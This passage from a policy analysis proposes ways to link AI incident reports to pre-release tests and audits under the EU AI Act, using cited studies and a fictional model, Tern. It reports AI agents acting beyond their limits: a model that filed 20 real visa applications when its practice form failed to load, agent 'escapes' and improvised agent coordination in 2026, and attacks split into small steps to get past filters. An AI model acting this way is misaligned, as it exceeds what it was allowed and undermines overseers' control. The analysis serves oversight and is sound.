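The proposals start from the limits of testing. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that audits before release may not prevent every incident, partly because models can show unexpected abilities afterwards. Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at the US standards agency NIST, told a summit in Delhi that most of the incidents that matter "cannot be reliably predicted before deployment", according to Business Standard's *Global coordination, clear standards key as AI scales* (2026). If so, an incident will often be the first sign that a test was wrong or missing.

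### Reporting events that weaken the safety case

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) links tests and incidents most directly. Before release, a provider would write a "national security case" with claims about why its model is safe enough. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, whether or not anyone was hurt. The provider would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, and the agency could coordinate an emergency response.

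For Halvorsen's fictional model Tern, this rule would have covered the failed attack on the water company, because the attack weakened the claim that Tern's filters worked. A regulator would have known about it a month before the criminal reached the hospital laboratory.

A 2026 case shows what the EU's harm-based definition of a serious incident leaves out. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The State Department processed none of them. It is hard to find any of the Act's four kinds of harm in this episode, but it contradicts a claim that the test was contained.

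The proposal's weakness is that the provider writes the claims, so a company that wants to file few reports would write vague ones. Almost no event would disprove "our safeguards substantially reduce cyber risk", while "our filters block attacks divided into small steps" would be disproved by one successful attack of that kind. The AI Office could counter vague claims by rejecting them before release. The 24-hour limit would also produce many hurried reports about events that harmed nobody.

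### Getting reports to people who can act

The AI Office heard about the fictional laboratory attack eight days after Pellworth, whose support agent carried it out, blocked the criminal's account. A simple reform would require the company that notices the harm to report it to the provider and the authority at the same time. The provider could then neither delay the authority's first warning nor decide alone that an incident was too minor to report.

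But app makers often misjudge the cause of an incident. Pellworth might blame Tern for a fault in Pellworth's own software, and the Office would receive a second report from Halvorsen about the same event. A shared incident number would deal with the duplicates, but the Office would still have to treat Pellworth's report as a warning rather than a finding. Lawmakers would also have to create the reporting duty.

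The Federation of American Scientists would open a US government reporting hub to companies, researchers, civil society and the public. Only government agencies could see sensitive technical specifications, and the public would get less detailed data. The White House's AI task force moved in the same direction in October 2026, when it told developers to disclose incidents immediately, Hoefer reports. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after AI breakouts.

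The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, is concerned with incidents that cross borders. In May 2026 it proposed an internationally distributed system in which governments, multilateral bodies and the leading AI companies would jointly detect, prepare for and respond to incidents. The Future Society's *International AI Governance* lists common reporting frameworks, secure information sharing and early warning among its aims. With such a system, European regulators could have heard about the summer's escapes from other governments as well as from the companies.

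Sharing warnings helps only if the recipients can act on them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that almost every evaluation body in its sample lacked the power to act on its own findings. Governments may also refuse to share. The White House reportedly did not want Britain's AI Security Institute to see new models before US authorities had tested them, and it would probably be at least as reluctant to share a report on a dangerous flaw.

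The Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* adds that a threshold for international action works only if it is clear who holds which data at each stage. For example, a rule that requires cooperation when an incident affects three countries cannot work if each country knows only about its own victims.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right of access to evidence. The AI Office already has strong powers of access to models, so in the EU the proposal would change more for independent evaluators, who now depend on contracts with the companies for access.

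### Saving the evidence

Access is of little use if the evidence is gone. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the traces of an AI incident by how quickly they disappear. A model's internal state and its context window (the text it is working from at that moment) disappear first, and companies rarely store them. Logs and searchable document collections last longer but change. Weights and training records last longest, but outsiders can rarely obtain them.

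An investigator's conclusions depend on their access. The company that made a model can check whether bad training data caused the behaviour. The company that uses it has the prompts and logs but can't inspect the model itself. An outside regulator may see only inputs and outputs, so its conclusions are weaker. The AI Office can demand much more access, but its decision may come after the provider has changed the model.

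Providers can update a model without changing its name, so an examiner who repeats a criminal's prompts a month later may be testing a different version. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list two unsolved problems: proving which version of a model produced a given output, and establishing a standard procedure for providers to hand evidence to outsiders. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments and found that none fully specifies what someone must preserve when a system is stopped.

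More than 400 people discussed similar problems at a NIST workshop in May. They recommended better evidence preservation and detailed records of deployed models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The workshop report also notes that an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. Examiners would therefore have to repeat an attack many times. The UK institute's replays of the GitHub attack show that a saved transcript can be enough for these repeat runs.

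A duty to save a copy of a system before repairing it would help with models as well as with hiring tools. But a model's logs may contain customers' secrets and personal data, and every extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft. Keeping only the logs of the affected sessions, and leaving the weights on the provider's servers, would address most of these risks. The rule must not delay an urgent repair, but copying a configuration should take hours at most.

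### Standard forms, and a study of what reports leave out

The OECD's common reporting framework is meant to let countries describe AI incidents in the same terms. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has proposed a standard set of components for mandatory reports. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* points out that the Commission's draft guidance is meant to follow the OECD's work but does not cover models.

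Common reporting forms make incidents easier to count but don't ensure that anyone explains what caused them. According to Business Standard, Marko Grobelnik, Slovenia's digital champion at the European Commission, said at the Delhi summit that current monitoring has no "notion of causality".

In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) checked whether 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations of AI agents each contained enough information to estimate the risk that an agent would act outside its approved limits. The reports and evaluations were published between January 2025 and 26 September 2026.

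Bouke treats an agent's work as a series of attempts. After each one, the agent has finished the task properly, stopped safely, done something outside its limits (an escape) or carried on. The probability of an escape on any attempt is

e = a × b

where *a* is the probability that the agent tries something forbidden and *b* is the probability that its surroundings let it succeed. If both are 10%, the risk is 1% per attempt. The risk is also 1% if the agent tries something forbidden only once in 100 attempts but nothing ever stops it. The provider should retrain the first agent and fix the second one's test environment, so a report that gives only the escape rate does not reveal what to repair.

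The total risk also depends on how long the agent keeps trying. If on each attempt an agent has a 1% chance of escaping and a 1% chance of finishing properly, and nothing else stops it, it has about a 9% chance of escaping within 10 attempts.

| Information needed | 22 incident reports | 102 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Could the agent have done the task within its limits? | 9 leave this unknown | Stated only where impossible tasks are part of the design |
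| Did the agent stop safely? | 5 do not mention stopping | 26 record it as a separate outcome |
| How many forbidden attempts failed? | Mentioned only where an attempt happened to fail | 23 separate blocked from successful attempts, 12 of them only partly |
| Did the agent fail or run out of attempts? | Not counted | 79 do not separate the two |

No incident report or evaluation contained everything needed. In 20 of the 22 incidents, the agent's environment allowed it to act outside its limits, and 19 involved open internet access. But the reports rarely include how often agents had tried and failed, so nobody can tell from them how much of the risk came from the model.

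Better incident records can suggest pre-release tests. According to OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack, no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Any provider could therefore test before release whether its agent stops when given an impossible task.

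The study has weaknesses. Its questions come from Bouke's own model, and its search was not exhaustive. A second reader, working independently, agreed with only 55% of the answers on whether a task was possible. Most of these disagreements were over whether a report had answered the question, which tends to support the complaint that reports are vague.

Bouke wants incident reports to state whether the task was possible within the agent's limits, whether the agent could stop and did, and how its environment failed to block it. They would also state how many agents took part and when the event occurred, was detected and was disclosed. These fields would suit the Commission's template for models but would add little to a report on a hiring tool.

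### Independent audits of whole companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to non-public information assess the leading AI companies as organisations. The audits would cover internal use of models, information security and how a company makes safety decisions. They could therefore examine the weak test environments and missed warnings behind the 2026 escapes, even if the company never sold the model involved.

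The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. It recommends AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, for leading developers generally, and AAL-2 soon for those closest to the state of the art. At AAL-2, auditors have more access and rely less on the company's word. The two highest levels are not yet feasible.

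Two features would join audits to incidents. A serious incident would prompt a new review, and auditors would state the assumptions behind every conclusion, with the conclusion lapsing automatically if one of them failed. If an auditor had approved Tern on the assumption that its filters caught divided attacks, that approval would have lapsed in November 2027. Halvorsen's Model Report, by contrast, remained current until the company approved a new version on 31 January.

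GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* also criticises the EU for not requiring an independent external investigation after an incident. GovAI notes that the investigations of the Hugging Face attack were voluntary and that their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

Auditors are scarce, and the companies they audit would normally pay them. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods and a body to audit the auditors, but these would take years to establish. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that test AI, which would benefit from more demand for audits. Audit methods are also immature. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits of how AI systems fit into their surroundings. About two thirds proposed an audit method instead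 of applying an existing one, although the search ended in 2024 and so missed recent practice.

There is a theoretical case for combining audits with incident reports. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a company that spends on preventing harm only as far as it expects someone to find evidence against it, and that controls part of that evidence. In the paper's worked example, the probability of harm is 37% when customers are locked in and nobody can audit independently. It falls to 27% when customers can leave more easily, and to zero when independent audits are added. The inputs are illustrative, so these figures are not estimates.

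Incident reports have a similar effect in the model because they give the regulator evidence that the company cannot suppress. That assumption doesn't fit the AI Act well, because providers file most reports themselves. It would fit better if app makers reported directly.

### The data that a working link needs

All of these proposals depend on matching each incident to the right test, which requires a small set of data in a consistent form.

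| Data | Purpose | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier for the model, its version and its filters | Finds the tests of the version involved | Everyone, including app makers and the public |
| Evaluation that covered the hazard, with the number of attempts and successes, or "none" | Shows whether the incident contradicts the evidence | AI Office and its evaluators; a national authority that needs it for a case |
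| Safeguards active at the time | Separates a failed safeguard from an absent one | AI Office and its evaluators; a general description for app makers |
| Logs of the incident and of similar failed attempts | Establishes the cause and how often it occurs | Investigators working on the case |

The identifier could combine a readable name with a hash, which is a short code computed from a file. The code changes if the file does. Halvorsen would register a new identifier whenever it altered Tern's weights, system prompt or filters, and Tern would send it with every answer. Pellworth could then quote it in a complaint without knowing how Tern works. Frequent updates would produce many identifiers, but software can handle them.

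Shared identifiers would also help the Office notice patterns. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* reports that an earlier comparison of the EU's rules with California's SB 53 found no way in either to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report. For example, ten app makers could each see one odd failure in the same version of Tern. The Office would need a channel for such minor reports, but a common identifier would let it count them together.

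Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities, notified bodies and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security, but it still allows authorities to exchange information and issue warnings. An Austrian authority investigating a hospital's software could therefore receive Tern's test result from the AI Office, if it needed the result and kept it confidential. The Office could not share the result with Halvorsen's competitors, but it could warn them about the method of attack.

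Sharing outside the EU is harder. Article 78 lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but does not regulate them, so an agreement with it might need another legal basis.

The article also requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data and to delete it once it no longer serves the purpose they obtained it for. Under a strict reading, the Office could have to delete a 2027 test result before an incident contradicts it. The Commission could resolve this by stating that the purposes include comparing test results with later incidents for as long as the model is in use. Logs containing many customer conversations should be deleted sooner.

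### Three ways to trigger an audit

Once the data exist, someone has to decide when an incident leads to an audit. A severity rule would require an audit after any death, serious harm to health or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Such a rule is simple and hard to evade once the harm is public, but whether it applies depends on luck. It would have applied to the laboratory attack only once the hospital announced that a patient had been in intensive care, and it would not have applied to the water company incident.

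A contradiction rule would require an audit when an incident conflicts with an earlier test result. The fictional hiring tool Tamis is the easiest case. In its provider's tests, it recommended women 93% as often as men, but at the Austrian hotel group the figure was 39%. The severity rule would not apply because no one died, but the tests clearly predicted the tool's behaviour in use poorly.

A single successful attack on a model may not contradict its test results. After Halvorsen added safeguards, 2 of 100 simulated attacks on Tern still succeeded, so the company could say that the laboratory attack was one of the expected 2%. The authority would need to know how many similar attempts had failed, a number that Bouke found missing from published reports. If Halvorsen's logs showed 6 successes in 40 attempts, the chance of at least 6 successes at a true rate of 2% would be less than 1 in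 5,000. Six successes in 300 attempts would be consistent with the test.

The rule also misses hazards that no test covered. Corvane's tumour-detection software missed 17% of tumours in women, but its tests had no separate result for women that this figure could contradict. A company that tests less has fewer results that an incident could contradict, so the rule should make a provider explain why no test covered the hazard.

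The mildest reform would leave the decision to the authority but add a deadline and a duty to give reasons. The AI Office might have 30 days after an incident report to either open an evaluation or record why it had not, and it would publish a summary of its reasons. This reform needs no precise threshold and lets the Office skip incidents that the provider has plainly understood and fixed. Its effect depends on how carefully the Office reads the reports, and if the duty were badly written, the Office could meet it with a stock phrase about limited resources.

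### An illustrative calculation

The figures below are invented to show how the designs differ. They are based on an assumed 360 incident reports a year, close to the 362 incidents that the public AI Incident Database recorded in 2025, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance*. That database is not a record of reports to EU authorities, and the AI Office could receive far fewer reports.

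Suppose that in 60 of the 360 cases the provider has left a serious weakness that an audit would find. An audit in any of the other 300 is a false alarm. The remaining assumptions are:

- The harm is severe in 24 of the 60 cases with a weakness and in 66 of the other 300.
- An earlier test covered the hazard in two thirds of each group, or 40 and 200 cases. The incident appears to contradict the test in 36 of the 40 and in 20 of the 200.
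- An Office that uses its own judgement, and has to give reasons, audits 30 of the 60 and 15 of the 300.
- An audit takes six people four weeks, and each person works 45 weeks a year.

| Design | Audits per year | Weaknesses missed | False alarms | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 90 | 36 | 66 | 48 |
| Contradiction | 56 | 24 | 20 | 30 |
| Discretion with reasons | 45 | 30 | 15 | 24 |
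| Contradiction, or no test of the hazard | 176 | 4 | 120 | 94 |
| Contradiction, with discretion for the rest | 82 | 12 | 34 | 44 |

The severity rule performs worst for the staff time it uses, because an incident's severity is a poor guide to whether the provider has fixed the cause. Auditing every case that had no earlier test would find nearly everything, but it would occupy 94 people, and the Office has about 125 staff for all its work. Explaining a missing test takes much less work than auditing it.

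The contradiction rule finds more weaknesses than discretion here only because the Office is assumed to spot half of them. If it spotted 36 of the 60, discretion would find as many as the rule. The last row assumes that the Office also spots half of the weaknesses in the cases the rule leaves over, which may be optimistic because those cases would often lack test results.

On these figures, it seems best to combine a mandatory audit when an incident contradicts a test with a reasoned decision on every other report. Most of these audits could be small. For Tern, a few specialists could try divided attacks through the ordinary interface and compare their results with Halvorsen's.

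### Whether automatic audits would discourage reporting

A provider has a reason not to file an incident report if it knows the report will trigger an examination. Under a contradiction rule, it also has a reason to describe the incident in a way that seems consistent with its test results.

In the calculation, the combined design finds 48 weaknesses and discretion alone finds 30. If companies hid reports evenly across all kinds of incident, they would have to hide more than 37% of them before the combined design did worse than discretion alone. If the contradiction rule were used on its own, hiding one report in six would remove its advantage. Companies would probably hide the worst cases first, which would make the real margins smaller.

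Aviation has had automatic investigations for decades. Since 2010, an EU regulation has required a safety investigation after accidents and serious incidents, with exceptions for some light aircraft and drones. These investigations aim to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Under a 2014 regulation on reporting, member states must not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches that they learn about only through a report, subject to national criminal law. In the United States, pilots can report safety problems to NASA instead of their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA generally waives penalties for inadvertent violations if the pilot reports within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes.

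Investigations can therefore coexist with a working reporting system if people who report honest mistakes do not expect punishment. The AI Office is less well placed to offer that assurance because it both examines providers and prepares the Commission's fines. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this is much weaker than the protection in aviation.

Incidents also go unreported for other reasons. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that hospitals, which then had no federal duty to report medical device problems, reported less than 1% of them to the Food and Drug Administration. It also found that hospitals were less likely to report more serious problems. This suggests that voluntary reporting does not make people candid.

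Follow-up may make reporting more useful. According to *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024), incident reporting in healthcare works best when it is linked to standardised corrective actions. The paper also cites evidence that transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, although only in high-income countries.

A version for AI could bar the Commission from fining a provider for an unintentional breach that the Commission learned of only from the provider's prompt and complete report. Concealment, false statements and gross negligence would remain punishable. The Commission could still restrict a dangerous model, because protecting the public does not depend on blame. Critics could fairly object that an AI company is far richer than a pilot and might treat reporting as an easy way to avoid penalties for careless testing. Excluding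 gross negligence only partly answers this objection, since lawyers would argue over what counts as gross negligence.

The comparison with aviation is also weak because a crashed aircraft is hard to hide, whereas an attack by an AI agent may be visible only in the logs of two companies. Immunity alone would not persuade a provider to report if it expects never to be caught. If Pellworth had to report directly to the AI Office, Halvorsen would gain little by keeping quiet.
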